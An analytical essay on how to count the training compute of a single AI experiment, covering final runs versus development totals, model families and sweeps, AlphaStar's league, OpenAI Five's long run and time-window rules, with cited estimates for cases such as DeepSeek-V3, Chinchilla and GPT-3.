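The Chinese company DeepSeek released its language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) listed the GPU hours used in each stage of training on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

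| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

This total covers one model, priced at an assumed rental rate. DeepSeek said it left out earlier research and "ablation experiments", which are trials that remove or change one part of a design to see what it contributes. The total also leaves out DeepSeek-V2, on which the company had already tested two of V3's main design ideas. It doesn't seem to include training the DeepSeek-R1 models either, although V3 learned some of its reasoning from one of them during those 5,000 hours. Whether V2 is part of the experiment depends on whether the unit is the model or the whole project.

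Outsiders could check the pretraining figure. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and it processed 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

or 38,000 petaflop/s-days. Spread over the reported chip-hours, this is 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip. It is 23% of the peak that Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use for the H800 with 8-bit numbers. They assume that pretraining on this chip usually achieves 15% to 35%, so the reported hours are believable. Epoch AI also found it implausible that DeepSeek had misreported its costs. The check isn't complete, because anyone can verify the size of a published model but only DeepSeek knows how many tokens it used.

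The figure attracted little public attention until DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January. Nvidia's shares fell almost 17% on 27 January, wiping out nearly $600 billion in value. Kahn (2025) reported that investors were reacting to Chinese models that seemed to match the best American ones at a fraction of the training cost.

Critics responded with larger figures. The investor Gavin Baker, quoted in Fortune (2025), argued that only a lab that had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research could produce such a model with a $6 million run. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated DeepSeek's spending at about $1.6 billion for servers and $944 million for operating them. TechSpot reported that DeepSeek had invested much more than the claimed $5.5 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, accepted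 the $6 million figure but objected to comparing it with the billions that American companies spend in total. Amodei ran a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls, but he was right to distinguish the cost of one training run from a company's total spending.

The criticism did not show that $5.576 million was wrong, because the critics were counting something else. The $1.6 billion is the purchase price of servers that last for years, not the total cost of development. DeepSeek shares the servers with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, and the two use them for trading and serving users as well as for research. The larger figure is about 290 times the smaller, but most of that ratio probably comes from comparing a purchase price with a few months' rent.

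A fair comparison uses the same unit on both sides. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million chip-hours with 30.84 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower performance. Llama used about eleven times as many chip-hours, on chips that can do about the same amount of arithmetic. Amodei put the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, so V3 was perhaps four to nine times cheaper to train. DeepSeek's saving was real, but much smaller than the thousandfold saving people calculated by comparing millions with billions.

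### How much compute goes on development

For years the best evidence on the ratio of a whole project to its final training run came from a few older language models. Cottier and colleagues estimated this ratio at 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2, based mostly on four cases. OpenAI's smaller versions of GPT-3 used 14% as much compute as the main run, which is certainly too low a figure for all development because it includes no failures. Meta's developers put the total cost of OPT-175B, their attempt to replicate GPT-3, at roughly twice that of its largest run. The final run of BLOOM, a model from an open research collaboration, used only 37% of the project's energy. The fourth case, an estimate for Meta's AI infrastructure as a whole, was one part experimentation to two parts training.

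The Allen Institute has since measured the electricity used in its own development work. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports 813 development runs for a series of models with up to 13 billion parameters. These runs used 459 megawatt-hours, compared with 913 for the final runs. Development took about half as much energy as final training, or about a third of the total.

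In the 2026 accounts for Olmo 3, the final runs, which here include post-training, took 1.49 million chip-hours and development took 6.85 million, or 82% of the total. Morrison and colleagues describe this as a rise from about 50%, but that understates the change, because the earlier paper's 50% was a share of training, not of the total. In the earlier paper, development took 680,000 of 1.65 million chip-hours, so its share of the total rose from 41% to 82%.

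Post-training explains much of the rise. The final runs of pretraining are so large that development was only 68.5% of that stage's chip-hours. In every later stage it was above 90%, because the successful run uses few chip-hours but the developers try many recipes before they settle on one. Between the two sets of accounts, chip-hours for final runs grew by about half, while total chip-hours grew fivefold. A forecaster who confused these two growth rates would be badly wrong about the next model.

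For the largest companies, the evidence comes from spending figures instead of logs. Epoch AI used press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, the second figure being one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research spending in 2024 and $5 billion for research and development (R&D) in total. Another $1.8 billion went on running models for users.

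Epoch AI then estimated what OpenAI had spent on the final training runs of models it released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, excluding preparatory "derisking runs". The most expensive was GPT-4.5's, for which Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges implies a cost of roughly $390 million. The final runs cost about $500 million in total, or a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute.

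The one-tenth share is a rough estimate, because the documents partly relied on projections for the end of the year and every input for GPT-4.5 is uncertain by a factor of about two. Assuming research costs of $1 billion instead of $2 billion would raise the share only to 12%.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs, again including post-training, made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. About 40% of the estimate for MiniMax's final runs comes from one video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but this is too low because the total still includes the research on those models.

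| Effort | Total ÷ final training | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | at least 1.14 | FLOP | Cottier and colleagues |
| OPT-175B | about 2 | Cost | Cottier and colleagues |
| BLOOM | 2.7 | Energy | Cottier and colleagues |
| Allen Institute models up to 13 billion parameters | 1.5 | Energy | Morrison and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 | 5.6 | Chip-hours | Morrison and colleagues |
| MiniMax | 4.4 | Company's R&D compute spending | Denain and Wu |
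| Z.ai | 8.1 | Company's R&D compute spending | Denain and Wu |
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 10 | Company's R&D compute spending | Epoch AI |

The company figures measure something different from the others. OpenAI's $5 billion includes basic research, models it never released and early work on later models, so the total cost of developing GPT-4.5 was probably well under ten times the cost of its final run. The range from Cottier and colleagues would put DeepSeek-V3's development total at $7 million to $22 million, and OpenAI's ratio would put it at $58 million. These estimates are guesses, but both are nearer to DeepSeek's figure than to $1.6 billion.

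The ratio of the whole project to its final runs should also be smaller in FLOP than in dollars. Chips sit idle more often during research, while people debug failed jobs or wait between runs, and idle chips cost money without performing operations. If final runs receive 10% of the spending and use the chips twice as efficiently as the other work, they account for 18% of the FLOP, and the ratio falls from 10 to 5.5. Morrison and colleagues (2026) mistakenly argue that lower efficiency in research would widen the gap in FLOP. A question writer who applies a multiplier from company accounts to a compute question will overestimate the whole project's compute.

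There seems to be no comparable split for a leading American company after 2024. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's R&D compute for 2025 at $4.1 billion, based on press reports, but gives no figure for final runs. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, but Epoch AI still refers to the 2024 estimate for how the company divides its R&D compute.

### The case for the narrow unit

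Final runs have a long public record, which helps both forecasters and resolvers. They are also easier to compare between companies, because each one produces a particular model that other people can often test, while "research" covers whatever a company chooses to include. Epoch AI combined OpenAI's figures for training and research because OpenAI's own split between them was too unclear to use.

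The narrow unit also tracks a model's capabilities more closely. Cottier and colleagues, who argue for measuring development too, accept that the final run "ultimately determines" those capabilities. A wide unit includes waste, so if two developers train equally good models but one first ruins three large runs, that developer has the larger experiment.

Supporters of the wide unit can reply that experiments make the final run better. Amodei calls an improvement that gives the same ability for less compute a "compute multiplier". He says leading companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and occasionally one of about 10. A developer that uses 90 units of compute on trials and finds a multiplier of 2 can then get as much from a run of 100 units as it used to get from 200, but the final run still counts as 100.

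Compute can appear to fall from one model to the next if only final training runs are counted, even if total development compute rose. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final run used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. But developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

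This is a good objection to inferring ability directly from the size of the final run, but it is only weak support for using the wide unit to measure ability. The wide unit counts compute used in experiments that yield nothing the same as compute used in experiments that yield a large multiplier. Useful ideas also spread between companies, so a developer can benefit from experiments counted in another company's total. Epoch AI also expected the dip to be temporary and OpenAI's next flagship model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

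### The case for the wide unit

For questions about cost, the whole project is a much better unit than the final training run. Somebody who reads that V3 cost $5.576 million could easily conclude that a start-up with $6 million could have built it, which is almost certainly false. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate that hardware cost $90 million over the whole of development, excluding staff, compared with $40 million for the final run, including energy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million, according to CTV News. Altman didn't explain what this covered, but it is hard to reconcile with the cost of the final run alone.

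Epoch AI's 2023 cost series covered only the compute for final training runs. That is a sensible choice given the data, but it leaves out much of what a developer pays.

Whether to use the development total, which includes experiments, or the model total arguably depends on who is paying. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor can learn what works from publications, rumours or a leading model's outputs, and then skip many of the experiments. The development total is therefore closer to the cost of getting a result first, while the model total is closer to the cost of repeating it. If this is right, companies behind the frontier should use a larger share of their R&D compute for final runs. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's, as expected, but Z.ai's is about the same as OpenAI's. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error ranges, so they can't settle the question.

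Attribution is a harder problem when resolving a question with the wide unit. The accounts for Olmo 3 are the most detailed available, but they don't give a development total for its largest model. They list 1.05 million chip-hours for that model's pretraining and 1.22 million for the reasoning version with post-training. They break down the 6.85 million hours of development by stage, but only for the whole family of two sizes and two versions. Some trials on the smaller size presumably helped the larger one, so there is no obvious rule for dividing the hours between the two sizes. Generating training data took another 4.9 million hours on a different kind of chip, and the accounts don't convert these to hours on the first kind.

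Morrison and colleagues recommend that developers at least publish a multiplier, the ratio of development compute to final-run compute. They cite their own accounts as evidence that this is feasible, even for a complicated series of models. If the leading developers did the same, a resolver could answer a question about development totals in minutes. For now, a resolver would have to pick a multiplier from evidence that ranges from about 1.2 to 10, and that choice could easily change the answer by more than several years of growth in cost would.

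## Architecture families and sweeps over many models

Many groups of trained models don't suit a development total, which counts small models as preparation for a large one. Developers release one design in eight sizes, publish a sweep because the comparison is the finding, or train agents that learn by playing against each other. A resolver has to decide whether such a group is one experiment or many, and the choice can change the total by a few per cent or by a factor of more than ten thousand.

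### What can tie models together

A question writer could join models because they share weights, a design, a training process, a research question or a paper.

If a single experiment includes all models that share weights, then a model and the later versions that developers train from it count as one experiment. The eight sizes of GPT-3 count as eight experiments under this test, because developers trained each one from scratch.

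Models in an architecture family share a design, and the family's scope depends on how much they may differ. "Transformer", the network design behind most language models of recent years, is far too broad a category to count as one experiment. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the training compute of GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM, which are all transformers. Training the largest versions took a combined 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but the models came from three separate developers.

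The definition "identical apart from size" is too narrow even for the GPT-3 models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) six times higher for the smallest model than for the 13-billion-parameter model. It also reports adjusting the weights after every 0.5 million tokens for the smallest model and every 2 million for the larger one. Developers routinely change these settings with model size, so a usable definition has to allow for that.

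Researchers often group models into families by product name. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) sorts 77 models into 21 families and counts Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3 separately. It also treats Code Llama as its own family, although Meta made it by training Llama 2 further. Code Llama's compute estimate therefore includes Llama 2's tokens. This overlap isn't a problem in a study of how compute predicts performance, but a question that summed compute by family would count Llama 2's training twice, once under Llama 2 and once under Code Llama.

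Treating models that share a training process as one experiment works when one program trains many models and passes results between them. This rule excludes GPT-3's smaller versions, which were trained separately. It could also include far too many models, since a company may use the same software to train all its models.

A shared research question is harder to use as the criterion for a single experiment. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI and the Chinchilla team at DeepMind both asked how to divide a compute budget between model size and data, so this criterion would merge sweeps that two companies ran two years apart. It might also exclude a commercial model that a developer trained to sell rather than to answer a research question.

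A shared paper is the easiest tie between models to check, but it is also the easiest to manipulate because the developer decides what goes into each paper. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) reported one search for image classifiers and another for language models, which most people would call two experiments. DeepMind described Gopher and Chinchilla in separate papers, although it built Chinchilla to test whether it could beat Gopher with the same compute.

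### One design in several sizes

Training the largest GPT-3 model took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, and training all eight sizes took 3.58 × 10^23. The seven smaller models added 14% to the largest model's compute because OpenAI trained every size on 300 billion tokens, which makes compute proportional to the number of parameters. If it had instead given each model tokens in proportion to its size, compute would have grown with the square of the number of parameters, and the smaller models would have added only 0.7%.

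Other families vary more. Based on the figures in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, the smaller versions add 2% to the largest version's compute for Chinchilla, 3% for Gopher and 28% for LaMDA, a Google language model that came in 13 sizes. The largest Chinchilla used slightly more compute than the largest LaMDA (5.63 × 10^23 FLOP versus 5.54 × 10^23), but the LaMDA family as a whole used more than the Chinchilla family (7.1 × 10^23 versus 5.7 × 10^23).

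For Llama 3, it matters which small models belong to the family. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta first trained models on budgets of 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP each to fit a scaling law. Extending the fitted curve to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP suggested a model with 402 billion parameters, and Meta chose 405 billion. Even a hundred runs at 10^22 FLOP each would add less than 3% to the flagship model's training compute.

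The smaller models that Meta released used much more compute than the trial runs. The 8-billion-parameter version trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 72 times the largest run in the sweep. That is about 1,875 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives about 20 as the ratio that minimizes error for a fixed training budget. Developers train small models well past this ratio because they are cheap to run afterwards. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions, which trained on similar amounts of text, together used roughly 19% as much compute as the flagship.

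When a model comes in several sizes, counting all the sizes as one experiment usually changes the total by less than the uncertainty in an outside estimate, but it can still decide a question when the totals being compared are close.

### Chinchilla and the models behind it

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find out how large a model should be for a given amount of compute. The paper lists 50 model sizes, from 44 million to 16 billion parameters, many of which they trained several times.

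"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" used three analyses to estimate the best model size for a given amount of compute. The first trained models of each size for four different lengths and found which size reached the lowest error at each level of compute. The second fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and varied model size within each. A model that is too small for its budget can't learn enough, and one that is too large sees too little text, so the error falls and then rises as size increases, and its lowest point marks the best size. The third fitted a single formula for error to the results of the first two. All three analyses implied that developers should increase parameters and training tokens in roughly equal proportion.

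The team then tested the prediction by training a large model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as Gopher, 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. (A more detailed count in the same paper gives 6.3 × 10^23.) Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about four times as many as Gopher. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

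If only the final run counts, Chinchilla is exactly as large an experiment as Gopher, because DeepMind deliberately gave it the same compute budget. That seems to leave out what was new about Chinchilla. DeepMind didn't release the model, and other developers mostly adopted the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which came from the sweep. There is a good case for counting the sweep as the experiment and the final run as its last data point.

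Nobody outside DeepMind knows how much compute the sweep used. The company never released the raw results. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the analysis, had to reconstruct part of the data from the published charts. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) still relies on that reconstruction, which covers 245 runs.

*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) estimates the sweep's total compute at 5.59 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming that DeepMind trained each of the 50 sizes four times, on 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter. If that is right, the sweep used almost as much compute as the final run.

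The estimate is probably too high. About four-fifths of it comes from the six sizes above 10 billion parameters, because it assigns more tokens to larger models. But according to a footnote in the original paper, models above 10 billion appeared only in the part with fixed budgets, where no run exceeded 3 × 10^21 FLOP. If DeepMind trained each of the six sizes at all nine budgets, and we count every run at the highest budget, they total 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding the estimate for the other 44 sizes brings the sweep to about 2.7 × 10^23. The true total could be higher, because DeepMind may have trained the smaller models for longer than the estimate assumes.

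Adding the final run gives 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP by the published estimate and 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP by the corrected one. A question about whether the experiment exceeded 10^24 FLOP would therefore resolve Yes or No depending on a guess about unpublished runs.

Even the number of runs depends on the training method. The same 2024 paper describes a method in which researchers train each model size once and branch off a short final phase whenever they want a result for a particular training length. It estimates that this would have reduced the compute for the Chinchilla sweep from 5.59 × 10^23 to 2.36 × 10^23 FLOP. The scientific content would be much the same, but the four separate runs at each size would become one long run with three or four short branches.

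### Searching over designs

In neural architecture search, a program trains many candidate network designs to find a good one. The candidates differ in more than size, so if an architecture family could vary only in size, a single search would count as thousands of experiments.

Zoph and Le used a small network, the controller, to propose designs for image classifiers. For each layer, it chose features such as the height, width and number of filters, which detect patterns. The system built each network, trained it for 50 passes through 45,000 small images, and tested it on 5,000 others. The test score was the controller's reward, so a high score made it more likely to propose similar designs. The system trained 800 networks at a time on 800 chips, and 12,800 in total.

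After the search, the researchers tried several training settings for the best design and trained it to completion with the best ones. The most accurate version, which had extra filters, had 37.4 million parameters and misclassified 3.65% of test images. Counting only the final run leaves out the 12,800 networks from the search.

OpenAI's 2018 post estimated the search at 22 petaflop/s-days (1.9 × 10^21 FLOP) by counting operations, or about 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP per network on average. Its hardware-based estimate was 31 petaflop/s-days, assuming the chips ran for 28 days. Later surveys give different durations. *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) gives three to four weeks on 800 chips, while a 2023 survey gives two weeks, which would halve the hardware estimate. This twofold uncertainty is much smaller than the factor of 12,800 between counting the whole search and counting one network.

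The argument for treating the search as one experiment is that each network's result changed what the controller proposed next, so later networks depended on earlier ones.

A program can also search by picking designs at random, in which case no network affects any other. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) compared random and guided search with equal compute and found that the best design from the guided search was more than one percentage point more accurate. If dependence makes a search one experiment, the guided search counts as one and the random search as thousands, which is awkward because they served the same purpose and produced fairly similar results.

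### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar is the clearest case for counting several models as one experiment. StarCraft II strategies can beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent that practises only against its current self may keep forgetting how to beat old strategies. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al.) describes a league of 12 agents that DeepMind trained together to prevent this.

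StarCraft II has three races, or sides, and the league had one main agent for each. Three "main exploiters" played against the main agents to find their weaknesses, and six "league exploiters" looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. A main agent spent 35% of its games on self-play, 50% on past players from across the league, and the rest mainly on opponents it had trouble beating. The system periodically saved a frozen copy of an agent as a new player, producing almost 900 players.

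A saved copy takes no further training, so those 900 players are not 900 training runs. The 12 agents account for more than 12 runs, because the system regularly reset the main exploiters to their starting weights and sometimes reset the league exploiters too. By the usual definition, each reset begins a new run. Only the main agents trained for the full 44 days without a reset, so the largest single run belonged to a main agent.

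Each agent used 32 of Google's third-generation TPUs, specialised AI chips. The paper's account of the infrastructure adds up to 256 processor cores per agent, so a "TPU" here must be an eight-core board with four chips. Anyone who takes it for a single chip will get a quarter of the right answer. Such a board can perform 4.2 × 10^14 operations per second at its peak. If the boards achieved 30% of that, each agent used

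32 × 4.2 × 10^14 × 0.3 × 44 × 86,400 = 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP,

and the league used twelve times as much, or 1.8 × 10^23.

This also helps interpret the two conflicting estimates of AlphaStar's compute. Cotra's figure of 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP is more than twice what one agent could have used even at peak speed, so it must cover several agents and probably covers the whole league. The other figure, 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, is about four times what all 12 agents could have used at peak speed, so counting more agents can't explain it.

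A main exploiter could not have trained alone, because its training consists of games against the main agents and their past versions. A main agent could have trained through self-play alone, but it would have been weaker, so its final strength also depended on the other agents' training. In a smaller version of the experiment, main agents that trained without exploiters reached a rating of 1,540 on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824.

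DeepMind (2019) said that the league began only with agents that had learned from records of human games, and used no agents from past experiments. A resolver can therefore add up the 12 agents without tracing earlier leagues.

### The price of a study with no final model

Some large studies produce advice on how to train models and have no final run. In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained tens of thousands of models at Google DeepMind to learn how settings such as the learning rate should change as a model gets wider. They combined three optimisers (procedures for adjusting the weights) with four parameterisations (rules for scaling a network's starting values and learning rates with its width). They tested the combinations at 14 model sizes, up to 26.8 billion parameters, with more than a dozen learning rates.

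In *Calculating the Cost of a Google DeepMind Paper*, a blogger who writes as 152334H estimated the cost of the study. The blogger went through the paper one group of experiments at a time, estimated the compute for a run of each size, and multiplied by the number of runs. The total was about 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4.3 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $12.9 million at $3 an hour. Google probably paid less than this rental price because it uses its own chips. ArnoldIT's *AI Research* (2024) took the post as a sign of a new kind of cost for Google.

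The number of runs is the weak point in the post's estimate. The paper reports which learning rates worked best but doesn't give the range tried in every sweep, so the post had to assume it. With three optimisers, four parameterisations and 14 sizes, each learning rate takes 168 runs. Twelve learning rates therefore take 2,016 runs and twenty take 3,360, and the study repeated much of this under several theoretical assumptions. An extra learning rate also takes far more compute at 26.8 billion parameters than at the smallest size, so a resolver would need to know the range for each size. Any trial runs before the published experiments would add to the total.

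The study was large even if the estimated total is wrong by a factor of two. The estimate is nine times the compute of the final Chinchilla run and about 1.6 times that of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. But if the researchers trained at least 10,000 models, the average run used no more than 5.4 × 10^20 FLOP, about a thousandth of Chinchilla. The study would therefore not appear on a list of the largest training runs, but it might rank near the top of a list of the largest experiments for a typical year before 2023. It would not have been the largest experiment in 2024, since Llama 3's flagship model alone used seven times as much compute.

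### Three rules compared

A question writer could deal with groups of models in any of these ways:

- **Largest member.** Count only the model that used the most compute.
- **Family sum.** Add up all the models in a family that the criteria define in advance.
- **Dependence.** Add runs together only if results pass between them automatically during training, so that removing some runs would change the others. Otherwise, count the largest.

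The table applies each rule to the four main cases and gives the results in FLOP. The families are GPT-3's eight sizes, the Chinchilla sweep with its final run, all the designs the image search could try, and the league's 12 agents.

| Case | Largest member | Family sum | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 to 1.1 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^23 |
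| Architecture search | about 1.5 × 10^17 (average network) | 1.9 × 10^21 | 1.9 × 10^21 |
| AlphaStar | 1.5 × 10^22 | 1.8 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^23 |

The largest-member rule needs the least information, and a laboratory can't inflate its result by relabelling old work. But a developer could easily stay under a threshold by dividing the training among many smaller models that work together. If laboratories put more of their compute into studies like DeepMind's, a question writer who uses this rule may also miss that shift. Merging runs can never lower the record, so the largest member gives a lower bound for the other two rules.

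The family sum comes closest to what a scaling study involved, but whoever draws the family's boundary can change the total a great deal. A laboratory can describe several generations of models as one family to claim a record, or give each generation a new name to avoid a legal threshold. The question writer therefore has to list the permitted differences between members before anyone knows the results, and "models with the same architecture" is not enough. The resolver also needs the compute of every member. Brown and colleagues published it for GPT-3, but DeepMind never did for the Chinchilla sweep, so a question about that sweep would probably have resolved as Ambiguous.

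The dependence rule gives the most sensible answers in the table, since it counts AlphaStar's league as one experiment without doing the same for every set of small models. Its weakness is the requirement that runs depend on each other "automatically". The sweep determined the size of Chinchilla's final run, but people read the results and made the decision. If a program had read the same curves and started the final run itself, a developer could argue that the whole study was one experiment. Laboratories therefore have a reason to connect their runs with a script if they want a large number, or to put a person between them if they want a small one.

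Requiring the runs to depend on each other would close most of this loophole. AlphaStar's main agents and exploiters each learned from games against the other, whereas nothing in the Chinchilla sweep depended on the final run. Architecture search would then be a borderline case, because the controller and the networks influence each other but an early network doesn't depend on a later one. A question writer who wants to include such searches should name them in the criteria and decide whether a random search counts.

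## Time limits and programmes without a planned end

Suppose a company keeps one model in training indefinitely and uses 100 units of compute on it every year. Each update builds on the last and changes the same weights, so most rules for grouping training jobs would treat all of this training as one experiment. After five years its total is 500 units, although the company's annual compute use has not increased. If the company trains nothing else, the experiment accounts for all of its training compute over that period. The XPT forecaster who doubted that the term "single AI experiment" would still make sense in 2050 expected long-lived models of this kind.

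With a limit of twelve months, the programme counts as 100 units however long it lasts. The limit removes much less when compute is growing quickly. If a programme's compute use grows fourfold a year, the latest twelve months account for three-quarters of all the compute it has ever used. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about that fast, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Not all of that is training, but at that growth rate a definition without a time limit would overstate the last year's effort by only a third. The overstatement becomes serious once growth slows, so a question about 2050 has to allow for slower growth.

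### Ten months of OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, the system that learned to play Dota 2, is the best-documented example of a long run. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI trained it from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. It had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of compute when it beat the world champions, OG, nine days before training ended, and 820 by the end. OpenAI's post about the match (2019) gives the rounder figure of 800.

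During those months, the game's publisher released new versions, and the researchers enlarged the network and let it use more of the game's features. OpenAI usually trained each major revision from scratch (OpenAI, 2018), but doing that every two weeks for a system this large would have taken far too much time and money.

The researchers instead used a set of techniques they called surgery, which fit old weights into a new network without loss of skill. To add units to a layer, for example, they gave the new units random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero. At first the new units have no effect on the output, so the larger network plays exactly as the smaller one did. Further training gradually puts them to use.

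OpenAI performed more than twenty surgeries on OpenAI Five. The largest, on 26 August 2018, raised the number of parameters from 44 million to 157 million. Berner and colleagues call all of this training a single run, which fits the usual definition. A rule that allowed no change of size or design would split the run at that surgery, if not earlier. When OpenAI Five lost to professionals that month, it had used about an eighth of its final compute, so a split at that surgery would give parts of roughly 100 and 700 petaflop/s-days.

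### The same skill for 150 petaflop/s-days

In May 2019 OpenAI began training a second agent, Rerun, from scratch, using only the final version of the game, network and code. By 12 July Rerun had used 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than a fifth of what OpenAI Five had used, and was winning more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

Both totals are defensible answers to "how much compute did it take?" OpenAI used 820 petaflop/s-days on the weights it switched off in April. Anyone who already had the finished code could train an equally good player with 150. But nobody could have begun with Rerun, because it relied on what the researchers had learned over the previous ten months. The better answer is 820 if the question is about the largest experiment, and 150 if it is about how much compute a machine needs to play Dota 2 at that level. The project as a whole used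 at least 970 petaflop/s-days.

Surgery also blurs the boundary between a final run and the development before it. OpenAI Five had used about 600 petaflop/s-days by mid-December 2018. If OpenAI had then restarted from scratch and used another 170 before the match, the final run would have counted as 170 instead of 770, for the same total compute. A developer that keeps its old weights is therefore credited with a larger final run than one that discards them. Berner and colleagues make much the same point and advise readers to take OpenAI Five's figure "with a large grain of salt", but they don't apply this caveat to Rerun.

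All these figures cover only the chips that adjusted the weights, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. Choosing moves accounted for another 30%, running the games on ordinary processors for 30%, and overheads for 10%. This contradicts the guess at the 2019 workshop that ordinary processors cost ten times as much as the specialised chips. Including everything raises the dollar cost a little more than threefold, rather than the elevenfold that guess implied.

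### Starts, pauses and restarts

A time limit could start at the project's launch, the first trial or the first step of the final run. The launch date depends on how a company describes its own history. The first trial is a definite event, but outsiders seldom learn when it happened. The training logs show when the final run began, and some developers publish the date.

Even the start date can be uncertain. OpenAI wrote in August 2018 that the current version of OpenAI Five contained parameters that had been training since 9 June, three weeks before the start date in the later paper. Either the paper's count starts late or OpenAI began a new run at the end of June. The difference in compute is small here, because the August version had used only 35 petaflop/s-days in total.

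The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also use the final run as the starting point. A model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run" (quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). According to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), everything the same developer does to the model afterwards is part of that lifecycle.

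The European rule therefore has a start but no time limit. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and updates it with 10^24 a year. If every update counts, the model passes the European threshold of 10^25 soon after its second year, although each year's updates use only an eighth of the original compute. Counting this way may be reasonable in a law about what a model can do, because early training still contributes to the model's abilities, but it is a poor measure of the size of a developer's current effort.

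Pauses matter when a time limit is close to the length of the run. OpenAI Five trained on 180 of the 296 days from start to end, because of restarts and returns to earlier versions. Epoch AI defines training time as elapsed time across all phases of training, and lists this run at 296 days. A nine-month limit would cut off the end of the run if it counted elapsed time, but not if it counted only training days.

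Deliberately returning to an earlier version of the model is harder to classify than restarting after a crash. The chips performed the operations that came after that version, but the final weights don't depend on them. Resolution criteria should specify whether this discarded work counts.

### The most compute in any window

A maximum duration is easiest to apply as a sliding window. If r(t) is the rate at which the experiment uses compute at time t, its size under a limit of length T is

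C(T) = max over s of ∫ r(t) dt, from t = s to t = s + T.

The resolver counts the largest amount of compute that the experiment used in any period of length T. The formula needs no start date, and time spent paused counts as part of the period. The question writer still has to say which jobs belong to the experiment.

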